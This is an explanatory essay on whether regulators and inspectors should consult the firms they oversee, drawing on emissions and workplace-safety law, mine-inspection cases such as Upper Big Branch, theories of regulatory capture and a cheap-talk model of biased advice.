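# Should oversight bodies consult the parties they oversee?

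## What consulting an overseen party can mean

An oversight body is a regulator, inspectorate, auditor or evaluator that checks or constrains someone else's conduct. Food inspectors and bank supervisors are familiar examples. Newer ones test the products of AI laboratories (companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that develop the most capable AI models). The overseen party is the person or organisation whose conduct is checked or constrained. Every oversight body must decide how much that party may learn about the checking beforehand and how much say it gets. Consultation is used broadly here to mean any arrangement that gives the overseen party information about a step of oversight or a say in it. Examples range from a phone call to fix the date of an inspection to a year of bargaining over a draft rule.

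Serious people disagree about whether to consult overseen parties. Supporters argue that the overseen party knows its own operations better than any outsider, that officials who don't understand those operations write unworkable rules, and that people obey more readily when somebody has listened to them. Opponents agree that the party knows more than its overseer, but argue that this makes it a poor adviser when it wants a lenient result, and that warning it of a check gives it a chance to tidy up first.

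Defenders of consultation are often thinking of a draft rule or an accusation, while sceptics are thinking of a surprise visit. Both can be right, so it helps to separate the different parts of oversight before asking whether to consult.

### Five stages, four degrees

Oversight has five stages. Writing the rule sets what the overseen party must or must not do. Designing the test settles what to measure, with which instrument, under what conditions, and what counts as a pass. Collecting evidence includes visiting, sampling and searching files. Deciding turns the evidence into a finding and perhaps a penalty, and publishing tells everyone else the result. One body may do all five, or several may share them.

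At any stage, the overseen party can have one of four degrees of involvement. At the weakest, the oversight body informs the party without seeking a reply. This includes advance notice, which means telling the party when, where or how a check will happen. At the second, the body asks for comment but can ignore the reply. At the third, the two sides negotiate terms, and the body gives something up to get agreement. At the strongest, the party has a veto and can stop the step altogether.

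Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* ranks the ways in which authorities involve citizens on eight rungs. Citizens who are only informed or consulted cannot make anyone heed their views. Partnership lets them negotiate, and the top rungs give them control. The participation spectrum of the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) runs in a similar order, from informing the public to letting it make the final decision. Arnstein wrote about people with too little power, for whom a higher rung is an improvement. The order of the rungs also makes sense for a company under inspection, but a higher rung is not necessarily better in that case.

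An oversight body can consult at five stages and to four degrees, so "consult or not?" becomes as many as twenty questions. As an invented example, a factory presses wood panels and burns its own bark and offcuts for heat. The smoke goes through fabric filter bags and up a chimney, and an inspectorate wants to limit the dust.

| Stage | Told | Asked for comment | Negotiates | Holds a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
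| Writing the rule | Learns the new limit before it takes effect | Comments on a draft limit | Bargains over the limit or the timetable | Can block the limit |
| Designing the test | Learns the measuring method | Points out flaws in the method | Agrees a test plan with the inspector | Can reject the method |
| Collecting evidence | Learns the date of the visit | Says which dates would suit | Agrees a date | Can refuse entry |
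| Deciding | Sees the draft finding | Answers the draft finding | Settles the case on agreed terms | Can block any finding |
| Publishing | Sees the report before the public does | Suggests corrections | Bargains over wording and omissions | Can stop publication |

Some of these cells are rare in practice, and a few would make oversight pointless, for example by letting a factory block any finding against itself. The cells describe only formal powers, so a company with just a right to comment may still get its way if it sends enough comments and nobody else sends any.

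### A factory and its inspector

The factory and its numbers are made up, but the laws around it are real ones from the European Union and the United States.

Suppose the inspectorate is considering a limit of 20 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of chimney gas but does not know what the filters can do. The managers know that the chimney emits about 12 milligrams with new bags and dry wood, and about 24 with worn bags, wet bark and the presses at full speed. They also know what it would cost to change the bags twice as often. They have every reason to mention the higher figure and leave out the lower one.

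The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which revised its law on industrial emissions, requires an authority to set the strictest limit that the plant can achieve, within a range that the best available techniques make possible. But the authority must base that limit on the operator's own assessment of whether the plant can reach the strict end of the range. The range gives the inspector some protection, since a manager who asks for 24 has to explain why the techniques behind the range would not work in this plant. The inspector lacks that protection where no range exists. For processes that the reference documents did not cover, the earlier *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010) had authorities consult the operator before setting conditions. Those are also the processes that an outsider knows least about and is least able to check. Early warning of a new limit gives the managers time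 to order better filters, but also time to lobby or to push an expansion through under the old limit.

The inspector can next consult the managers about the measuring method, because they know when the dust peaks, which can surprise an outsider. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Clean Air Act National Stack Testing Guidance* (2009), which covers tests of factory chimneys, advises testing under the normal conditions that most challenge the plant's pollution controls. If the rule caps the amount of dust, that generally means running the plant at high output. If the rule requires the filters to remove a percentage of the dust, say 98 per cent, a lower output may often be the harder test. An inspector who ordered full production in both cases could unknowingly make the second test too easy. EPA also found that going over the plan with the factory first led to fewer misunderstandings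 about the method, fewer errors and fewer repeat tests.

The same knowledge can spoil the test. Boilers need regular soot-blowing, a blast of steam that knocks ash off the heat exchangers and sends some of it up the chimney. A manager who helps design the test might suggest a time when nobody blows soot. EPA prevented this by classing soot-blowing as routine operation, which a factory may not suspend for a test. The agency could do this only because someone there knew about soot-blowing.

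On the day of the visit the managers know how old the bags are and what is in the fuel store. With a week's warning they can fit new bags, burn the dry wood and slow the presses, and the reading at the chimney will be 12. American practice goes further than a warning. The factory arranges the test itself and has to notify the regulator. The eCFR, the US government's online code of federal regulations, sets the general notice period at 30 days, so that an observer can attend. For hazardous air pollutants the period is 60 days, which also leaves time to review the factory's test plan. EPA wants a date that suits both sides. It accepts that a factory may tune the burner or change the filter bags beforehand, provided that the test plan records the adjustment and any observer is told before the test begins. This approach relies on disclosure instead of surprise, so its reliability depends on how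 well the factory keeps its records.

Air-quality monitoring offers some evidence of how much it matters when overseen parties know the dates of checks in advance. Many American monitors run only one day in six, and EPA publishes the calendar a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared monitored and unmonitored days in satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had been close to the legal standard, and was almost nil when the same county's air had been clean. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, which makes coincidence unlikely. A large wood-products industry strongly predicted a large gap; such plants often run below capacity, which leaves them room to adjust. The data describe the air over whole districts, though, so they cannot show that any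 particular plant polluted less on monitored days. Local governments, which face their own penalties when a county fails the standard, may have helped reduce pollution, since cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue public air-quality warnings on monitored days.

Suppose the inspector's instrument reads 23 against the limit of 20, and the inspectorate drafts a finding of breach. The managers know that a filter bag tore that morning and that a fitter replaced it by noon, but the inspector cannot tell this from the reading. The tear matters legally because American rules do not treat a malfunction as a representative condition for a performance test. If the managers see the draft, they can correct an honest mistake. They can also produce a maintenance log that nobody can verify, or telephone a minister. But they can no longer change the sample, so consultation is much less dangerous at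 this stage than it was the week before. The right to be heard, the legal principle that a party may answer the case against it before an adverse decision, also applies here.

Finally, an authority can consult the operator about its report. Under the European Union's 2010 directive, the authority had to send the report to the operator within two months of a site visit and make it public within four. The inspector may not know which details would reveal the factory's resin recipe to a competitor, but the managers do. A redaction, the removal of material from a report before publication, protects the recipe, but it can equally well hide an embarrassing number that someone has labelled confidential. A factory that reads the report first also has time to fix the filters, prepare a statement or go to court. Kassow and Lee (2015), two lawyers writing about the directive, described German companies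 that went to court to challenge the authorities' power to publish inspection reports. The courts accepted that the authorities may, in principle, publish them.

### Capture, legitimacy and gaming

Regulatory capture occurs when an oversight body comes to serve the overseen party's interests over the public's. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that anyone alleging capture must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively to bring it about. If the inspectorate raises its limit from 20 to 25 after hearing from the factory, that alone doesn't show capture, since 20 may have been unachievable. They also distinguish weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves the public better off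 than with none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing both it and the agency. They think that weak capture is probably common and that observers diagnose capture far too readily. An 1892 letter is often cited as evidence of capture. In it, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that this was an interested party's prediction and doesn't show what the commission did.

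Information capture is bias that arises because the overseen party supplies most of what the overseer knows, and nobody has to intend it. *A Theory of Soft Capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2017) models a regulator who can either pay to investigate a firm or pass on the firm's own information, which is free but less accurate. Passing it on saves the regulator the expense and profits the firm, without a bribe. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term more narrowly to mean control over a rule through sheer excess of information. American agencies must consider everything that participants send them, so a well-funded industry can overwhelm the staff with technical detail. Wagner thinks this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the industry has no plan to manipulate anyone.

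Procedural legitimacy is people's acceptance of a decision because they think it was made fairly. It gives inspectors a reason to hear from a factory even when the inspectors expect to learn nothing. Lawyers often defend strict procedure on this ground, and add that it keeps special interests from capturing agencies. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley argues that this defense is overdrawn and harmful, although he grants that procedure plays some part in both securing legitimacy and preventing capture.

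Gaming means improving the measured result without improving the conduct it stands for. If a factory hears of a visit and permanently installs a better filter, the notice has worked. But a factory is gaming the test if it fits new filter bags for the day and then goes back to using them past their useful life. The two look identical during the visit, and only a later, unannounced check would tell them apart. Skipping measurements can also be a form of gaming. Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for local governments that skip air monitoring when they expect bad air, and found that one monitor in Jersey City, already under suspicion, took samples 33 per cent less often on days with a pollution alert.

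### The factory alone, or everyone

So far the inspector has talked only to the factory, but the neighbours know which nights their washing comes in grey, and the workers know how old the bags really are. Consulting only the overseen party is a different policy from consulting everyone the decision affects, and an argument for the broader policy does not automatically support the narrower one.

European law opens some stages to a wide range of participants. Governments, industry, and health and environmental groups exchange information to produce the reference documents behind the emission ranges. The 2010 directive also requires authorities to give the public concerned an early chance to take part in decisions on new permits, then to publish the results of their consultations and explain how they took them into account. However, under the European Union's 2024 revision, officials may see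 confidential business information once they have signed a secrecy agreement, while the other participants normally get a version that does not identify the plant. As a result, the groups best placed to challenge the factory's figures have less detailed information to work from.

Wider consultation cannot help at every stage. Telling a factory's neighbours the date of a surprise inspection amounts to telling the factory. Only the party accused in a draft finding has a claim to answer it. The case for hearing everyone is strongest when an agency is writing a rule, but an open invitation does not produce equal participation. Wagner describes how groups with little money drop out of American rule-making as the issues multiply and grow more technical, because they lack the time and expertise to read what others have filed. An agency can therefore invite everyone to comment and still hear mostly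 from the industry.

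## The right to be heard and the legal limits on advance notice

A factory owner facing a fine has a stronger claim to be heard than one who would merely prefer a different rule. One reason is respect, since officials who use state power against someone owe that person their reasons and a chance to reply, even if the reply changes nothing. The other is accuracy, since officials who hear only their own side make more mistakes. Both reasons usually support holding a hearing. But if the evidence is overwhelming, as when a dozen cameras filmed the offence, a hearing will hardly improve the decision, and respect is the only reason to hold one.

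### Can a company claim respect?

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a US Supreme Court judgment on how much of a hearing the government owes people, Powell (1976) quoted an older opinion that called the right to be heard before a grievous loss "a principle basic to our society". The principle is harder to apply to a corporation, which has no feelings, than to a person who is about to lose a pension.

The people behind a company do have feelings, and in a small firm the difference hardly matters. When a federal safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, Inc., a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho, in September 1975, the man who refused to let him in was Bill Barlow, its president and general manager. In a corporation that belongs mostly to pension funds, a manager whom a report is going to name can still claim a hearing, but that protects the manager's reputation and not the company's.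 (British public inquiries send warning letters to people they expect to criticise for much the same reason.)

Another version of the respect argument suits companies better because it concerns how officials behave, whoever they are dealing with. *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (White, 1978), the Supreme Court judgment that followed Barlow's refusal, held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches covers business premises as well as homes. Colonial merchants had suffered badly from British customs searches, and the Court saw the ban as a protection against arbitrary officials. A company can invoke that protection without claiming to be a person. But this argument mainly supports an independent check on officials, which a judge can provide without consulting the company.

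For large companies, then, the case for a hearing must rest mainly on accuracy. A hearing improves accuracy when the party knows something the official doesn't, like the torn filter bag in the factory example, and the official can verify it. It can make decisions worse if the party is good at producing plausible stories and the official is short of time. Hearings also correct only the errors that hurt the company, since a company that an inspector wrongly cleared will not ask for one.

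Someone else has to complain about those errors. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*, for example, a miner's representative who reports a violation can ask for a review if the inspector declines to act, and must be given written reasons. Experiments can test whether hearings also make people more willing to comply, which would be another reason to hold them.

### How much of a hearing?

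Neither argument settles whether the party should get a letter, a meeting with an official or something close to a trial. American courts decide this using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved. After obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote that it had provisionally found him no longer disabled, gave its reasons, and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled. The agency made its finding final and the payments stopped. He could have asked the agency to reconsider and later requested a hearing before an administrative judge. Instead he sued,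 arguing that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing before he lost the money. He relied on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which Justice Brennan's opinion required a hearing before a state cuts off welfare.

The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. Justice Powell told courts to weigh three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it;
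3. the public interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost.

As rough arithmetic, an additional safeguard is worth having if

*fall in the chance of a mistake × loss from a mistake > cost of the safeguard to the public.*

This is a simplification, and Powell himself warned that fairness involves more than a case-by-case weighing of burdens.

Eldridge's private interest was smaller than it looked, because he would receive the arrears if he won. He could still wait more than a year for them, but disability benefits, unlike welfare, were not based on financial need. On the risk of error, Powell thought that most disability cases depended on doctors' reports, which can be presented well in writing, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. On the public interest, he expected almost everyone to demand a hearing if payments continued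 until it was held. The cost could then come out of other claimants' benefits.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (FindLaw, 2024) records that the two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Their figures for reversed decisions ranged from 3.3 per cent overall to 58.6 per cent of the reconsidered cases that claimants appealed. Powell gave neither figure much weight because claimants could add new medical evidence at every step, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence available at the time. Any oversight body that measures its accuracy by counting successful appeals will have the same problem.

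Respect is not one of the three factors, so a court that applies them strictly would never order a hearing just because someone deserved one. Still, Eldridge received a letter with the provisional finding and answered it in writing before he lost anything. The Court relied on this when it refused him an oral hearing at that stage.

### A fine and a shutdown

In the invented factory example, the reading is 23 against a limit of 20, and the proposed fine is $50,000. If a written reply would cut the chance of a mistaken finding from 10 per cent to 5, it would save the factory $2,500 on average and take an official perhaps a day. A three-day oral hearing that cut the chance further, from 5 per cent to 4, would save another $500 on average but cost far more. So the factory should get the draft finding and a chance to answer it in writing. An oral hearing makes sense if the case depends on whom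 to believe, for instance on whether the fitter changed the bag that morning. A fine can also wait, because the dust has already gone up the chimney and a month's delay does the neighbours little harm.

Suppose the inspector finds the press hall full of fine wood dust that a spark could ignite, and wants to close the factory. Closure might cost $200,000 a day, and nobody will compensate the company for lost orders. The inspector has an hour to decide, so a mistake is also more likely. Both factors favour more procedure than for the fine, but the public interest outweighs them because the dust could explode before a hearing took place. It makes sense to close the factory first and hear the company within days. The inspector can still take five minutes to ask the shift manager what is happening. Powell's opinion repeats an older requirement that a hearing come "at a meaningful time", and a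 hearing six months after the closure would be too late to meet it.

US mining law follows this order after an accident. Under the U.S. Code, an inspector at the scene may issue any orders they consider appropriate for people's safety. The company gives its views afterwards, through the recovery plan it must submit for approval.

Urgency does not always justify acting before hearing the parties. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2009), which governs how the European Union enforces its competition law, allows interim orders when competition faces serious and irreparable damage. But it requires the European Commission, which enforces that law, to hear the companies first. A cartel or an abusive monopolist usually does its damage over weeks, which leaves time for a short hearing, whereas a dust explosion happens too quickly for one.

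### Surprise first, hearing later

European competition law allows surprise searches but also gives companies an extensive right of reply in the same case. Companies that fix prices keep much of the evidence in their own files, and a warning would give them time to destroy it. The European Commission's *Inspections* page calls these searches "dawn raids". The Commission must tell the national competition authority in good time before a search, but it does not have to tell the company.

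The officials arrive with a written decision that states the subject and purpose of the search. They can enter the premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff about documents. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021), companies must by law submit to a search ordered this way. Under the regulation, a company that hands over incomplete records or breaks a seal can be fined up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover. If it keeps the officials out, it can also face a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it does so.

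At this stage the company's protection comes from judges. It can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice afterwards. To search a director's home, the Commission must have a reasonable suspicion that relevant records are there and must first get a national judge's approval. The judge checks that the search is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot demand the Commission's file or question whether the search is necessary.

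Once the Commission has built a case, it sends the company a statement of objections, which sets out the accusations. The company can then read the Commission's file, except for internal documents, correspondence between authorities and other companies' business secrets, and reply. The Commission may base its decision only on objections that the company has had a chance to comment on, so it must put any new accusation to the company before relying on it. Complainants take part too, and other people with a sufficient interest can apply to be heard. Before the final decision, a committee of national competition authorities gives its opinion on a draft. The procedure is easier to understand given that the fine can reach 10 per cent of the company's total turnover.

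As with the factory's dust sample, the hearing is safer because the Commission already has copies of the emails. Some risk remains because a company that knows exactly what evidence the Commission has can fit its explanation to what is missing.

The same regulation requires the Commission to publish drafts of its detailed procedural rules and allow at least a month for comments. When the Commission publishes a decision, it names the parties and states any penalties, taking into account the need to protect business secrets. The European Union's AI Act also gives AI companies procedural rights.

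### Asking employers about surprise inspections

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 makes it a crime to warn an employer about a workplace safety inspection without authority. The penalty is a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both. The sponsor of the House bill told Congress that advance notice had been a prime cause of the breakdown in enforcing an earlier labour law, the Walsh-Healey Act.

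The ban has exceptions. OSHA's *Advance notice of inspections*, a regulation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration that enforces the act, permits notice in four situations:

- there is an apparent imminent danger, and the employer needs to deal with it at once;
- the inspection works best after hours or needs special preparation;
- the right people might otherwise be absent;
- the local OSHA director decides that notice would make an effective and thorough inspection more likely.

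The last exception is broad. But notice normally cannot exceed 24 hours, and an employer who receives it must promptly tell the workers' representative, if there is one. That makes it harder for the employer to prepare a story that the workers would contradict.

Bill Barlow asked the inspector for a warrant and, when the inspector had none, refused to let him in. The Supreme Court sided with Barlow by five votes to three, so an inspector must get a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The government objected that owners would fix or hide violations in the meantime. Justice White answered that a judge could issue the warrant *ex parte*, meaning without the owner present, and the inspector could then return unannounced. The inspector would not need evidence of a violation and could instead show that a neutral plan, based for example on how workers are spread across industries, had selected the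 business. The three dissenters thought that issuing warrants on such easy terms departed from the Constitution's requirement of probable cause, and they would have allowed these inspections without a warrant.

OSHA then changed its regulation, in December 1978, to make clear that it could seek warrants without the owner's involvement. It consulted no one first, although the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a US federal agency to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from the public, consider them and explain the final rule. This process is called notice-and-comment rule-making. An agency doesn't have to hold an oral hearing for an ordinary rule, and it can skip the comments for interpretations, policy statements and internal procedures. OSHA said its change fell within those exemptions, but a federal court in Pennsylvania disagreed and struck it down. A divided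 appeals court upheld that ruling in 1980, although most other courts that considered the matter had accepted OSHA's authority.

OSHA had to consult employers on whether it could seek inspection warrants without notifying them first. It published the proposal in May 1980 and received 116 comments on time and 14 late ones. The final rule, *Obtaining Warrants on an Ex Parte Basis and Prior to Attempting Entry* (1980), addressed the objections. Some employers argued that a hearing before each warrant would weed out groundless complaints. OSHA replied that contested hearings had delayed inspections in the Dallas region by ten to sixty days, and that one New York case was still undecided after eight months. Only about 2.5 per cent of employers refused entry, but that came to almost 1,400 refusals a year.

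The comments also included evidence against the employers' case. Several employers conceded that a company would inevitably attend to its hazards between an inspector's arrival and the walk around the site. Another participant submitted a memo in which a company told staff where OSHA would be the following week and pointed out that they had the advantage of time. These are anecdotes from people with a stake in the outcome, and they don't show how common such behaviour was. The employers' admissions still have some value as evidence because they went against their own interest.

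Some commenters called the consultation spurious because OSHA kept seeking warrants without owners present wherever no court had stopped it. OSHA admitted the practice but denied that it had already made up its mind. The consultation did change the rule, though it gave employers no say over the dates of inspections. After complaints that the draft gave no guidance on when officials could get a warrant before trying to enter a workplace, OSHA added examples, such as a history of refusals or a distant site.

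### Upper Big Branch

The ban on advance notice is stricter for mines. *What qualifies as 'advance notice' under the Mine Act?* (Doran and Lopez, 2022) traces it to the years before the 1977 Mine Act, when people telephoned coal mines to say that inspectors were on their way. The act forbids giving anyone advance notice of an inspection. Its one express exception lets the health secretary give notice of visits that only gather information, for example about the causes of disease. If a miner reports an imminent danger, however, officials must tell the operator immediately. *Prohibition of Advance Notice of § 103(a) Inspections* (Stricklin and Merrifield, 2010) acknowledges that this almost always gives away the coming visit.

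Mine operators know roughly how often to expect inspectors, though the law keeps the exact timing secret. Every underground mine gets at least four full inspections a year. A mine that releases more than a million cubic feet of methane a day also gets a spot check at least once every five working days, at irregular intervals. The operator and the miners can each send someone to accompany the inspector.

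An inspector who arrives at a mine unannounced may still not surprise the people underground. In *KenAmerican Resources, Inc. v. United States Secretary of Labor*, appeals judge Helene White (2022) described an example from April 2012, when inspectors came to a Kentucky coal mine after an anonymous complaint and told the dispatcher not to alert anyone below. An inspector listening on the mine telephone at another entrance, six miles away, heard a miner ask whether there was "any company outside" and the dispatcher reply that he thought there was. The inspector testified that crews also used codes, such as asking about rain on a sunny day. The ride to the working areas took about 35 minutes, long enough for miners to hang ventilation curtains, bolt the roof and clear up loose coal.

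The company lost its argument that the ban applied only to government officials. It had contested an $18,742 penalty for ten years, during which an administrative judge ruled in its favour twice and a review commission reversed both rulings. Hearings are expensive, as Powell said, but in this one the parties disagreed about what the dispatcher had said, and live testimony can help resolve that kind of dispute.

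The best-known case is the Upper Big Branch coal mine in Montcoal, West Virginia, owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. An explosion there on 5 April 2010 killed 29 miners and put two survivors in hospital. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which had been responsible for inspecting the mine, investigated and concluded that a coal-cutting machine had most likely ignited methane. The methane explosion then set off coal dust, which carried the blast through the mine, according to MSHA.

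MSHA found that mine staff routinely warned the people underground when federal and state inspectors arrived, which allowed employees to conceal violations. The mine's chief of security had told staff to give the warnings. The company also kept two sets of books, and Government Executive's *Mine safety agency offers self-criticism in probe of 2010 disaster* (2011) reported that hazards noted in the internal set were missing from the one for inspectors. MSHA listed the illegal warnings among the root causes of the explosion, along with the false records, the intimidation of miners and failures in training. EHS Today's *MSHA Says Corporate Culture Led to Upper Big Branch Mine Explosion* put the resulting fine at about $10 million.

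A criminal case also supports MSHA's finding of concealment, which the agency had a reason to stress because it helped to explain why its own inspectors had not prevented the disaster. A federal court convicted the security chief of lying to MSHA about the warnings, and the trial evidence showed that they were an established practice. It is harder to say how much the warnings contributed to the explosion in April 2010. The Kentucky inspector's list of quick fixes included loose coal and ventilation, which clears methane, so a warning could plausibly hide the hazards that mattered at Upper Big Branch. But the warnings occurred alongside several other abuses, so their separate effect can't be determined. They also didn't hide everything, since MSHA already had an extensive record of violations at the mine, and the investigation brought criticism of the agency as well as the company.

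Later that April, MSHA began surprise inspections at 57 coal mines with poor records and caught operators warning their crews at two of them. The true number may well have been higher, because discreet warnings are hard to detect. In 2012 the U.S. Department of Labor said that some operators were still warning their employees when inspectors arrived.

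## How advice from an interested party helps and misleads

Miners who hear that an inspector is coming can change what the inspector sees. Even when officials see everything, a company can sway them through what it tells them and what it can do for them. Economists and lawyers have several theories of how this happens, which differ on who is at fault. In some theories, politicians or officials trade favours with the industry, while in others everyone in government is honest and the industry still gets more than it should. A remedy for one problem may do nothing about another.

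### Buying rules and buying silence

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He cited the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures raised prices by at least $5 billion a year in total, or about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. Hardly anyone will spend an evening studying oil policy to save $25, but an oil company with millions at stake will. Voters also have to judge a party on hundreds of policies at once, so a politician who resists the oil companies wins little gratitude and makes a determined enemy. In Stigler's theory, industries get favours in return for votes, campaign money and help for the party.

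Stigler tested his theory of economic regulation on American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances, since trucks competed poorly on long hauls. Both patterns fit his theory. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, but a state concerned only with the public interest might have made the same choice. His results on occupational licensing were weaker, and he acknowledged that more than half of the statistical relationships were not significant. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people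 now identify it with the idea.

Stigler thought preaching to railroad commissioners was futile unless somebody changed the political support the commissioners depended on. If he is right, whether agencies consult industry matters less than it seems, because an industry that gets its way through elected politicians loses little when an agency refuses to meet it.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988; journal version 1991) place the problem inside the agency instead. Their model has a firm, an agency that regulates it, and a Congress that means well but relies on the agency's reports. The firm's costs are either low or high, and at first only the firm knows which. The agency investigates and sometimes finds out. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it learns by reporting that it found nothing.

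A low-cost firm gains if the agency overseeing it doesn't tell Congress that its costs are low. If Congress finds out, it will pay the firm just enough to cover them. Otherwise the firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one and keep the difference, so it has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet. Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are uncommon, but officials may keep quiet because they hope for a job in the industry, value their friendships there, or want to avoid public criticism.

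Congress can outbid the firm by paying the agency a bonus for evidence. Suppose silence is worth $1 million to the firm, and a favour worth $1 to an official costs the firm $2 because favours are clumsy and risky. The firm can then offer at most $500,000 worth of favours, so a bonus of that size keeps the agency honest. In general, the bonus is large enough if

*bonus × what a dollar's worth of favours costs the firm ≥ value of silence to the firm.*

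Bonuses use public money, so Congress also tries to reduce what a firm gains from the agency's silence. When the agency reports nothing, Congress gives a firm that appears to have high costs a weaker reward for cutting them. A low-cost firm then gains less by posing as a high-cost one, but a firm whose costs really are high has less reason to economise, and prices rise.

In the factory example, the inspectorate's staff might discover that the plant could easily keep its dust down to 12 milligrams but still write "inconclusive" in their report. This is harder to catch than a false reading, because an honest inspector who found nothing would write the same word.

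### Too much to read

In Wagner's account of information capture, officials can lose control of a rule even if they want nothing from the industry. She blames what she calls filter failure. An appeal court limits the length of a brief, and sometimes sets its margins and font, so lawyers have to decide what matters before they file it. American rule-making has no such limit. A company can send an agency thousands of pages without having to do any of the work of reading them, and court rulings encourage it to send too much rather than too little.

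The damage builds up gradually. A group that lives on donations has trouble explaining to its donors why another memo on filter fabric matters, so it may drop out halfway through. The agency then loses the people who would have told it which of the industry's claims were wrong or irrelevant. By the end, the record favors the industry, which is also the only party still following closely enough to threaten a lawsuit. Wagner adds that even staff who began strongly committed to their agency's mission may be relieved to let the industry write the rule, since it gets the job finished.

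She would make participants condense their submissions and have courts defer more readily to an agency that had heard vigorous argument from several sides. She would also let staff draft ideas early, away from lobbyists and lawsuits.

The filings are only a partial test of Wagner's theory. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on American AI policy and found that businesses cited less evidence than universities or civil society groups in comments of the same length. They see little support for the idea that comments alone capture regulators. But comparing comments of equal length leaves out the volume that worries her, and many of the calls and meetings she describes never appear in a comment file.

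### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Even an honest inspector with plenty of time can learn only a limited amount from an adviser who wants a different result. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out this limit in *Strategic Information Transmission*, using a model in which an expert who knows the truth sends a message to a decision-maker, who then acts. The expert wants a somewhat different action than the decision-maker does, and both know it. The expert can lie without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check the message.

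Suppose the inspector wants to set the dust limit at the lowest level the factory can reliably achieve. That level could be anything from 10 to 30 milligrams, with every value equally likely, so without advice the best choice is 20. The managers know the true figure and would like a limit 2 milligrams higher, to give themselves some margin.

If the inspector believed whatever number the managers gave, managers who could achieve 14 would say 16. An inspector who expected this might subtract 2, but managers who expected the subtraction would say 18, and so on. The inspector therefore can't trust an exact figure, but may be able to trust a vaguer claim. If the managers can say only "low", meaning below 16, or "high", meaning above 16, the inspector sets a limit of 13 for "low", halfway between 10 and 16, and 23 for "high", halfway between 16 and 30.

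Now the managers have no reason to lie. If they can achieve 15, they want a limit of 17, which is closer to 13 than to 23, so they say "low". If they can achieve 17, they want 19, which is closer to 23, so they say "high". At exactly 16 they want 18, which is equally far from both limits.

Economists usually put this problem on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the managers' bias of 2 milligrams out of 20 becomes 0.1. Call the bias *b* and the dividing line *a*. The decision-maker acts at *a*/2 after hearing "low" and at (1 + *a*)/2 after hearing "high". An expert exactly on the line wants *a* + *b*, and this must lie halfway between the two actions:

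*a* + *b* = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], so *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the expert can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the decision-maker acts at 0.15 or 0.65. One measure of the benefit is the drop in expected squared error, the average squared gap between the action taken and the right one. Advice reduces it from 1/12, or 0.083, to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. For the factory, the typical error falls from about 5.8 milligrams to 3.5.

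A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. At 0.05 the expert can credibly make three different claims, and the squared error falls to 0.016. As the bias grows, the dividing line moves towards zero, reaching it when the bias is 0.25, or 5 milligrams. At that bias or above, the managers would say "high" whatever the truth, so the inspector learns nothing by asking. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

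"Low" is more informative than "high" because it narrows the answer to a range of 6 milligrams rather than 14. An adviser's admission against interest therefore deserves more weight than a self-serving claim. Employers' concession to OSHA that companies tidy up once an inspector arrives mattered for this reason. Even the self-serving claim is better than no advice when the bias is small. The managers also gain on average from being believed, because an uninformed inspector might set a limit that they cannot meet.

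This assumes that the managers want a limit only slightly looser than the truth would justify. A company that wants the loosest limit available, whatever its filters can do, will always say "high". A modest bias is more plausible when the company has its own reasons to control the dust, such as neighbours who might sue. The inspector may also misjudge the size of the bias. But real advisers can often support a claim with test results or a maintenance log, and the law may punish them for lying, so their advice can be more informative than it is in the model.

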